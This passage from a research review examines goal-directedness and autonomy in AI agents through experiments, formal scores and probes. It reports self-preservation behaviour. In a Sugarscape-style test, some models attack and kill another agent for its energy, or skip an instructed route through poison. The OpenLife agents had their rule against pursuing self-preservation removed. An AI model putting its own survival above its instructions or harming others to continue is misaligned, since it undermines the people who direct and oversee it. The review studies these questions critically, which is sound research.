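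In cycles 3 to 5, the agent considered how such algorithms fail and proposed a second, negative pheromone to mark routes that should be avoided. It wrote out the steps of a new algorithm, which divides a route's attractiveness by

1 + τ^γ

Here τ is the amount of negative pheromone on the route, and γ sets how strongly it repels. If γ is 2, for example, a route with τ = 3 is a tenth as attractive as it would be without negative pheromone.

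The agent spent the next two cycles on the mathematics of a network with only two routes, working out when the algorithm would settle and when it would oscillate. It then planned an experiment in a grid world and wrote a simulation in Python, although it could not run code. In the last cycle it traced the program by hand and found four bugs, including a possible division by zero. It was planning to fix them when the run ended.

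The agent stayed with one subject for ten cycles, though nobody had asked it to and it received no reward. It had a goal in the sense that its notes described one and its later work matched them. These notes could be read without a probe, unlike the Sokoban network's plans. But Szeider did not edit the notes to see whether the agent would change course, so the match is the only evidence that they controlled its behaviour.

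### What the prompt supplied

Szeider's prompt named no task, but it was not neutral. It described the agent as "autonomous" and "designed for continuous exploration", explained that the agent existed in cycles, and instructed it to choose what to explore. This gave the agent an activity, exploring, and an obvious subject to write about, its own unusual existence. The prompt may explain why all six models found something to do, but it can't explain the differences between them, since they all received the same one.

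The operator also supplied ideas. A Gemini agent asked about its purpose, learned that the experiment was meant to show "what emerges when an agent has freedom to investigate whatever interests them", and then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent asked the operator what would count as winning their game. He answered that the game could not be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent then wrote about how an ending gives things meaning. Opus and Sonnet agents sent about eight messages per run, while o3 agents sent fewer than one on average, so the operator had the most chances to influence the models that examined themselves.

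What agents do without a task also depends on their tools. In their study of models' preferences, Wang and colleagues also asked 20 models to write about anything they wanted. Another language model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. The same models behaved much less alike when they were given "free time" with a terminal and web access. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals or program Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Some of Szeider's agents may therefore have turned to philosophy partly because they could do little except write.

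Many models do very little if the prompt is shorter. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave ten mostly small or older models instructions such as "Do what you want." The agents worked in folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables, which contained problems that needed attention. In 80.3% of 1,800 runs, the agent wrote no file and ran until it reached the turn or time limit. It usually read the records, often several times. Only 18.7% of runs led to a file or a task of the agent's own, compared with 16.0% in a folder without such records.

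Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In the folder without records, it produced something in 10.7% of its runs, whereas in Szeider's program it stayed active in all three. The figures are not directly comparable, because Szeider's agents mostly produced text in their notes and messages, but the contrast suggests that his prompt and loop helped keep the agents active. Kozachek and Srivastava's agents also had no way to contact anyone. In about a third of the runs with records, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, so some of the apparent lack of initiative may have come from being unable to ask for one.

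Kozachek and Srivastava also tested the effect of wording directly, using four paraphrases of their prompts with two small models. Llama 3.1 8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the paraphrase, but it always wrote filler. Qwen2.5 7B usually wrote nothing, and when it did write a file, the contents generally agreed with the records. The wording thus strongly affected how often a model acted but not the kind of thing it did. In one setting, Qwen stated in every run that it needed an instruction when given one paraphrase of "Do what you want.", but never did so when given another.

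### Familiar projects

If the prompt does not specify an agent's goals, much of their content probably comes from training. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the ability to set its own tasks. At the start of each run, the program prompted it to propose a task, taking into account a file of its own notes from earlier runs. The model could also list, read and write files.

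Without user requests, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data. The agent solved its tasks well but was much worse at choosing them. It explored its environment only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often kept rereading the same files.

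The agent also repeated tasks simply because it sometimes did not record that it had finished one, or recorded the result but not the task, and so set itself the same task in the next run. Its tasks were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to store the task, action and outcome together. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent adjusted its next task, but it did not save the request and soon went back to the kinds of task it had set before. Without the notes, then, the agent had no lasting goal to guide its choice.

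More capable models also tend to repeat particular projects. *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* describes an informal experiment in which changkun repeatedly gave coding agents a clean computer and no goal. Claude built the Game of Life every time, and OpenAI's Codex built a to-do app. The Game of Life was also a common choice in the free-time sessions that Wang and colleagues ran.

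As with the aversion to tedious work, Wang and colleagues doubt that developers trained these preferences on purpose. They turned some of the models' free writing into questions that would call for similar answers, then had the models choose between these and real questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the questions based on free writing, although developers mainly train models to help people with practical requests. This is evidence against deliberate training, but the training text could still have influenced the preferences, since the Game of Life is a standard programming exercise there.

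Training also affects how much a model explores. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to explore an environment without a task, and measured how many of the environment's important places, objects and states each agent discovered. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average, but 18.8% after reinforcement learning on specific tasks.

A richer environment can bring out more varied behaviour. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 agents based on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. The island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour, the program reset the island and cleared each agent's context but kept its notes. The agents built towers, arranged the cubes into pictures, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics.

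One agent had recorded that nobody could place the rock. It later tried again from a different height, succeeded, and carried the rock to a summit to use as a step towards a taller peak. When its jump from the rock fell short, it fetched cubes, stacked them on the rock and tried again. The agent clearly changed its strategy to pursue a goal it had set itself. From the fifteenth hour on, though, it settled into laying a different pattern on the ground every hour.

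After their time on the island, the agents generally did better than newcomers at set tasks such as building a tall tower. When Cloos and colleagues deleted an agent's notes about a technique, the agent did worse at the task that needed it, and when they deleted a false belief, it did better. The agents were therefore using skills recorded in their notes, but this experiment does not show why an agent chose one activity over another. Most of the agents ran with a file that described them as curious and easily bored, though five others ran without it. The program also prompted the agents to continue whenever they stopped. Some replied with only a full stop, several times in a row.

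### Twelve weeks on a budget

None of Szeider's agents tried to keep running beyond their ten cycles. The six agents in OpenLife had a reason to try, because every call to the language model used up part of the budget they needed to survive. Masumori and colleagues ran them for about twelve weeks up to mid-June 2026. Two used Claude Sonnet 4.6, two used Gemini 3.1 Pro, one used GPT-5.4 and one used Gemma 4, a smaller model run locally.

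The program ran each agent at a set interval, which the agent could later change. A language model retains nothing between calls, so with each call the program supplied files describing who the agent was and how it should act. The agent could rewrite these files, and background processes proposed changes based on what had worked before. Other memories formed a network of short statements, linked when a language model judged them related. The agents could use websites and online services, post in public, and talk to people and one another on Discord, a chat platform.

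At first, the program woke the agents every five minutes, and one agent used most of its daily budget waking at night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, that agent named itself "sami" and rewrote its self-description as a message to the next self that would wake. To find an audience, the agents first posted in large quantities, but this brought little response, so they moved towards more distinctive writing and building relationships.

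To find out how much of this activity the agents started themselves, the researchers classified about 10,500 Discord messages. They counted a message as a reaction if somebody had written within the previous 15 minutes and as spontaneous otherwise. Almost all messages were reactions in the first weeks, but most were spontaneous by the end.

The largest change, a steep rise in spontaneous messages, followed an edit to the prompt. OpenLife runs on existing software whose default instructions called the agent a personal assistant, told it "You have no independent goals" and forbade it to pursue self-preservation or resources. In late April, the researchers removed these instructions and described the agent as artificial life. They also changed the labels in its past conversations from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot cleanly separate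 the agents' own development from the effect of this new description. The agents had no assigned task before or after the edit, so how a prompt describes an agent may matter as much as whether it contains a task.

"Spontaneous" also has a narrow meaning here. A scheduled wake-up starts the agent even when nobody has written to it. And if everyone on the platform writes less, a larger share of messages will follow 15 quiet minutes and count as spontaneous, even if the agents have not changed. This may partly explain why the spontaneous share stayed high after 9 May, when total messages fell.

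On that date, the 15-dollar daily allowance replaced the agents' starting balance of 600 dollars. The first income came more than a month later. On day 79, sami published a collection of 20 of its essays, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars.

Masumori and colleagues attributed the agents' failure to support themselves partly to the agents and partly to the internet, where phone verification and tests for human users keep agents from opening accounts. They observed that a model that was good at solving problems it was given was much worse at identifying the ones it had to solve to survive. So the agents did not maintain themselves in the sense that Barandiaran and colleagues require.

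In its announcement of the sale, sami wrote that writing and surviving had "connected for the first time". Statements like this are weak evidence of what drives an agent. *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a later experiment in which four models worked on an impossible task and rated how unpleasant it was on a scale from 1 to 7. Using a tool that was described as restoring their balance, but did nothing, lowered the ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had little effect. The ratings therefore depended on the wording the models had just read, even though the task had not changed.

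OpenLife has other limits as a test of autonomy. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers kept adding processes and tools during the run. The agents could also find out that they were part of a project on artificial life, and several discussed it. Above all, the project had no control group, such as agents that kept the original instructions. Masumori and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment.

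### Two agents and no food

Two of the same researchers had earlier run an experiment with controlled comparisons, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). It used a simulated world modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still uses 1, and finding food provides 50. Agents die if they run out of energy. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

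The prompt explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In half of the trials, the prompt also included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

In a separate test, the agents did have a task, which was to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one condition and led through poison in the other, where the prompt warned that stepping on the poison would soon kill the agent. The table gives the percentage of trials in which an agent attacked or carried out the instruction.

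| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Obeyed, safe route | Obeyed, poisoned route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
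| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials with the original prompt and in all trials with the "game" prompt. So even these older models showed no general instinct to survive at another agent's expense.

GPT-4o's attacks mostly stopped when it was told, in one extra sentence, that the situation was only a game. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that its aggression had reflected a real survival instinct. But a model with a firm goal of surviving should still pursue it after reading that sentence. The drop fits at least as well with a model that infers what kind of story it is in and acts accordingly. The experiment also seems to have had only six trials per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth. If so, chance alone would produce a difference as large as GPT-4o's about 8%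 of the time.

The prompt may also have suggested the attacks. Agents were told they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the form they filled in at every step had a line for naming a victim. Softer wording made little difference in preliminary tests, but the form still included the option to attack. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training on human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. Such training would explain why a model recognises a fight for survival without being told to win.

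The treasure test is better designed because the agents had the same task in both conditions and only the danger changed. Four models obeyed in a third of the trials with poison, and three of those models had always obeyed on the safe route. GPT-4o often stopped at the edge of the poison or turned back.

However, avoiding the poison doesn't necessarily mean putting survival above the task. An agent that cared only about the treasure might also look for a way around the poison, because it can't collect the treasure if it dies on the way. The models that always obeyed got about 7 squares north on the poisoned route, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe one, so the poison may well have killed them before they reached the treasure. A version in which the poison took effect only after the agent had collected the treasure would separate the two motives, because then only an agent that valued its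 own survival would have a reason to avoid the poison.

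## Measuring goal-directedness: formal scores and a language model in a grid world

Masumori and Ikegami built their treasure test for one kind of agent in one simulated world, so nobody can compare its results with those of tests that use a maze or a lever. Other researchers have tried to define goal-directedness as a number they could calculate for many kinds of agent. They disagree about whether that number should measure how well a goal predicts the agent's behaviour, how fully the agent uses its abilities, or how much the agent's own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next.

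### How well a goal predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. MEG measures how much better an observer can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

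The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. An agent may pursue it well or badly, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the agent could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, which avoids further assumptions about how the agent behaves. For a single decision, these policies have the form

P_β(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

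If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more reliably. The score of a policy π uses the value of β that predicts π best:

MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log P_β(decision) − log(1/number of options) ) ]

The sum covers all the agent's decisions, and E_π is the average over what the agent actually does.

Suppose a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction then also gives that direction a probability of 80%. With natural logarithms, the score is

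0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions (it is 6.9 for ten choices like this one), so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

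If nobody knows the agent's goal, researchers can search a class of utility functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues measured scores for both the true goal and the best-fitting goal in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where the agent has to get past a cliff while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. Both scores fell towards zero as the researchers made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the agent still acted optimally, but the score for the true goal fell because reaching a larger target is weaker evidence of having aimed at it. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to aim only at those.

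The score depends heavily on which outcomes the utility function can include. If it can include the agent's own actions, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because its behavior perfectly fits the goal of taking those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. But if researchers leave out the outcome the agent actually pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

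MEG also can't distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if an agent can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. An agent that always fetches a key to get through a door may therefore score just as high for fetching the key as for getting through the door.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead compare two ways of producing a policy. One version of their score divides how likely a policy is to result from optimising a reward found in only a few places by how likely it is to result from optimising a reward spread over many. They train a classifier to estimate this ratio. A similar classifier could detect whether the language model LLaMA-2-7B had been trained with feedback on one token per text or on all of them.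 This is evidence that the difference in training is detectable, but Xu and Rivera assume that sparser feedback makes a model more goal-directed.

### Whether an agent uses its abilities

A mouse with a poor sense of smell may do its best and still find the cheese only 80% of the time. MEG gives it 0.19, the same as a mouse with a perfect nose that often doesn't bother. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a score that separates the two by comparing an agent's performance with what its abilities allow:

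GD = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

Suppose an agent could build a tower 10 units high if it made full use of its abilities. Random actions would produce a tower of height 2, and the agent builds one of height 8. Its score is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. A less able agent that builds a tower of height 8, the highest it can, scores 1, as does the mouse with the poor nose.

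The difficult part is estimating what an agent could achieve. Everitt and colleagues did this in Blocksworld, a simulated world in which a language model stacks three to five blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest tower it could out of two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. For a 10-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by about 1 centimetre, and the average of 16 measurements by about 0.25 centimetres.

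In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers added the errors from this test to the true heights of the blocks in the building task, picked the two blocks that then seemed tallest, and recorded the height of the tower those two blocks made. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the achievable result.

In another task, the model was given the heights of the blocks and had to divide them into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, it had to build those towers while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building.

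Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, all since superseded. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, but they also appeared to fall slightly short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poor towers without taking any more. The larger tasks' longer text did not explain the drop.

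The scores differed from task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan, so their scores were low. The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks and, apart from the Gemini models, roughly similar in a persistence test, where a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, though not to the level its abilities allowed.

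If a model doesn't do its best in the separate tests, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the tower example, an estimate of 9 instead of 10 would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.86. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing a different goal rather than none.

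### Independence from the surroundings

Researchers who equate autonomy with independence need a different measure. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, used two formulas that Bertschinger and colleagues had proposed:

A₀ = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ | Eₙ)

A* = I(Sₙ₊₁ ; Sₙ)

Here Sₙ is the agent's internal state at step n, Eₙ is the state of its environment, and I is mutual information, as in the formula for empowerment. A₀ measures how much the agent's present state helps to predict its next one when the observer already knows the state of the environment. It is meant for agents that cannot affect their surroundings. A* is meant for agents that can affect their surroundings, and it leaves the state of the environment out of the calculation.

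An agent whose state only copies what it sees has an A₀ of 0. A clock that steps through 12 states regardless of what happens around it has an A₀ of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The measure therefore captures independence from the environment, whether or not the system has a goal.

Ingel and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat the sequence 2, 1, 1 while the environment hid some of the symbols. They trained 30 networks at each of 11 probabilities of hiding a symbol. The agent's state and the environment together gave information about the agent's next state. A₀ accounted for a small share of this information when at least half of the symbols were visible, but for most of it when most symbols were hidden. Networks that had to remember the pattern therefore depended less on what they saw. The researchers also tested the same networks with 20% of the visible symbols falsified. The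 correlation between a network's success in this test and its reliance on its internal state, measured without the false symbols, was stronger in the settings where more symbols were hidden.

The other experiment used a 5-by-5 grid with food that appeared in the corners. The researchers defined the agent's internal state as the corner or corners it was heading for. In one version, the food rarely disappeared before the agent could reach it, so the best policy was to always go after it. Once the agent had learned this, its internal state gave no information about its next state beyond what the food's location gave.

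Ingel and colleagues report that both measures of autonomy fell during training in this grid. In their discussion, they describe the overall trend in both experiments as a rise through most of training, then a fall as behaviour approached the optimum. They suggest that an agent has fewer choices when it behaves optimally. So an agent can get better at pursuing food while its measured autonomy falls. A* can also stay above zero in an agent that only follows the food, because food that usually stays in place makes the agent's next destination predictable from its current one.

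### A language model finds its way

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined tests of behaviour with probes of the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model whose weights OpenAI has published. Their paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML.

The researchers drew each grid in text, with a symbol in each square to mark a wall, an open square, the agent or the goal. They asked the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible, one move at a time. The experiment could show whether the model kept track of this goal and acted on it, but not whether it would set a goal for itself, because the prompt supplied one.

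The agent could see the whole grid. The researchers had first tried hiding squares until the agent came near them, but the model often turned back for no reason or headed for known dead ends, and so did the more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking. Both models reasoned mostly about the next step and rarely about what they had already tried. These failures would have made it hard to tell a lack of skill from a lack of goal-directedness.

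The grids were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares wide, with six densities of walls, from open space to a maze without loops. The model made ten attempts on each of ten grids for every combination of size and density. It chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always chose an optimal move in open grids, but did so only 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes.

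Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, flipped them along a diagonal, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's results. A model that had only learned to head right, like the CoinRun agent, would fail on a grid whose goal had moved to the left. But comparing averages can miss a smaller bias. If the original grids had goals in all directions equally often, a model that was worse at moving left would do worse on some rotated grids and better on others, and the average would stay the same.

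### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% took it towards the key.

In a third design, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without a key. But its share of optimal moves was slightly higher when the key was present (76.0% against 74.3%).

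Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. Langosco and colleagues' key-collecting agent, by contrast, learned to value keys from rewards in the game itself. The prompt's explanation of how keys open doors, and its emphasis that the agent must pick up the key first, may also have contributed. Repeating the test with a neutral object, or without that explanation, would help separate the two influences.

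### Maps and plans inside the model

A model may make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly. To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activity just before it began to reason. Each probe took this activity and the coordinates of a square, and predicted what the square contained. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a decoded map.

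The best type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% on grids 11 squares wide. It found the right areas for the agent and the goal but often labelled several neighbouring squares as the agent or goal too, and it was worse at locating walls. Even on the largest grids, its best guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position.

A simpler, linear probe got only 39.1% of squares right on grids 11 squares wide, so the information was not stored in a form that a simple probe could read well. This makes it more likely that the powerful probe worked out part of the map itself instead of reading it from the model. After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded maps fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's activity from a broad picture of the grid towards the next action.

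The researchers next calculated which moves would have been optimal if the decoded map had been the real grid. The last column of the table covers only moves that were mistakes in the real grid.

| Grid width | Moves optimal in the real grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
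| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate. The share was 88.4% in grids with few walls but 37.4% in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

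These figures are less striking than they seem, because one or two of the four directions are usually optimal, so even a map with the agent and the goal in random places would make roughly a quarter to a half of all moves look right. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded map at every size, which would be odd if the map accurately recorded the model's beliefs. The researchers attribute this to choosing a single position each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to count as right.

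Other probes predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. The best one predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from the model's activity before reasoning and 66.5% from its activity after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. From activity before reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is an easy standard to beat, though, because paths often continue in a straight line. Larger probes did not do consistently better, which is some evidence that the probes were not solving the maze themselves.

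To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced part of its activity with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. They chose pairs of grids that required different moves and that the model had answered correctly. Replacing the activity in one of three tested layers never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Replacing it in all layers together always did, but that comes close to giving the model the other grid, or the answer it had reached there.

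The Sokoban network was much easier to steer. The researchers suggest that the language model spreads information over many layers, so a probe can read the information from one layer even though changing that layer has no effect. That is plausible, but without a successful narrower intervention, nobody has shown that the decoded maps or plans guide the model's moves.

### What behaviour can't reveal

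Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even perfect knowledge of an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. Their proof is for an agent that chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They assume that this model is correct about the effects of every action in the training environment, and that observers know these effects too.

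Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients happen to have a certain blood pressure. The AI then treats new patients, who all take a second drug that gives them this blood pressure. Two internal models, A and B, agree completely about the training environment but disagree about the new one.

| Situation | Treatment 0 succeeds | Treatment 1 succeeds | The AI chooses |
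|---|---|---|---|
| Training, according to A or B | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, according to A | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Second drug, according to B | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

The models can disagree because the training data contain nothing about how the other 60% of patients would respond at the new blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues calculated how much this gap matters. In the example, the smallest advantage that the AI could attribute to treatment 1 is

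P₁(Z and success) + P₀(Z and failure) − 1 = 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4

Z means that a patient had the relevant blood pressure in training, and the subscript gives the treatment. The largest possible advantage is +0.8. Since the range includes zero, an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

More relevant experience narrows the range. Suppose 90% of the training patients had that blood pressure and responded to the treatments as the 40% did. The smallest possible advantage would then be 0.9 + 0.45 − 1 = 0.35, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1. But if an observer knows only that part of the environment will change, not how, no amount of data from the original environment will rule out any action.

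All this assumes that observers know the agent's goal. If the agent has learned an unknown substitute, observers can't infer any limits on its choices in a new environment from its past behaviour. But if the substitute usually agrees with the intended result, the limits are wider and can still be informative. In the medical example, when the substitute counts at least 90% of the intended successes as successes, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.64.

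Behavioural tests can still be useful despite these results. Bellot and colleagues also proved that observing an agent in several environments gives tighter limits than observing it in one, and that knowing how causes are connected can also help. Outcome devaluation similarly creates a situation in which two explanations predict different behaviour. Richens and colleagues showed that if an experimenter can give an agent new goals, the agent's choices between them can reveal its model of its environment.

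Evidence from inside the agent can narrow the possibilities further, so Arghal and colleagues combine it with behaviour. If an observer could establish that the medical AI used model A, they could predict its next choice. Probes alone would not establish this, because the AI might not use the information they decode. Predicting behaviour in situations that nobody can test in advance therefore remains a serious problem, especially when interventions fail.

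### Is there an objective fact to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to the whole project of measuring goal-directedness. They argue that a score describes how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples show technical gaps in definitions based on behaviour. If a maze contains no cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that looks for cheese. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every policy is equally good at reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues' score is zero when the agent's actions can't affect the outcome, which covers at least some of these cases. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such problems are fairly easy to fix, and that comparing performance with ability could help.

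They consider it harder to specify the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or only to stop another mouse from getting it. Each description can be made more detailed, and many of them may fit the same behaviour. Other agents make the goal even harder to specify, because a mouse that walks away from the cheese while another watches may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. A full analysis requires a model of what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

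Inferring goals from an agent's internals raises different problems. Two networks may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. A goal may also depend partly on the agent's environment. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow need not represent cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as evidence that networks do not encode goals directly. But the experiment tested whether one classifier could recognise a task in the raw weights of many separately trained networks. Unlike the interventions on the Sokoban and cheese-maze networks, it did not test whether a representation in one network guides that network's behaviour.

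Their argument about descriptions is stronger, but choosing a description does not determine the result. An agent can still fail the test after researchers have specified the outcomes, the candidate goals and the environment. Researchers can also compare rival descriptions by creating situations in which the descriptions differ, such as by offering the mouse a yellow toy and a piece of white cheese. No experiment can compare every possible description, so the result supports one goal only over the alternatives the researchers considered.

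Rajcic and Søgaard still accept that such a score can be useful if researchers state its assumptions and use it only where those assumptions are reasonable. For more complex settings, they recommend realistic simulations with several agents, in which researchers can watch for persistence and responses to social norms without first deciding what goal each agent has. This would avoid some of the difficulties of naming a goal in advance, but researchers would still have to decide what counts as persistence.

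### What each method can detect

The methods fail in different ways, so a system can score high on one and low on another. The clock has a high A₀ but pursues nothing. The agent that always chases food pursues it reliably, but its internal state adds no information beyond the food's location.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss or mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Whether a candidate goal predicts behaviour better than chance | A goal that nobody included; the difference between a means and an end; low skill mistaken for weak pursuit |
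| Performance compared with ability | Whether an agent uses its measured abilities for a given goal | Careless work in the ability tests; competing goals |
| Information-theoretic autonomy | How much the agent's own state determines its next state | Whether that state represents a goal |
| Probes | Information about a goal, map or plan in the agent's activity | Whether the agent uses the information |
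| Interventions | Whether changing a representation changes behaviour as predicted | Representations spread over parts that the researchers did not change together |

None of these methods shows where a goal came from. GPT-OSS-20B got its destination from a prompt, but a model that chose the same destination itself and moved the same way would get the same behavioural scores. To study how an agent acquires or selects a goal, researchers have to vary its training, history or needs, as the experimenters did when they deprived rats of salt.

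## Genuine agency or sophisticated conditioning: the cases compared

The salt-deprived rats worked for salt because their bodies lacked it, whereas GPT-OSS-20B headed for a square because that was the instruction in its prompt. The table compares all eight cases on five questions, including where the goal came from.

| Case | Who set the goal? | Does the agent represent it? | Does changing the representation change behaviour? | Does strategy switch after failure? | Does action continue without feedback? |
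|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats pressing levers | Bodily needs; training taught them what a press brings | Yes, judging by behaviour | Spoiling the food reduces pressing; nobody altered the representation directly | Yes in mazes; not tested with levers | Yes, for a while |
| Recurrent network on bandits | Training; the network infers the good arm | Yes | Changing its input does; nobody altered the estimate itself | Yes | No, it needs to see rewards |
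| Sokoban player | Training | It represents plans; nobody has found a separate final goal | Yes | Yes, often before it moves | Yes, but it sees where the boxes are |
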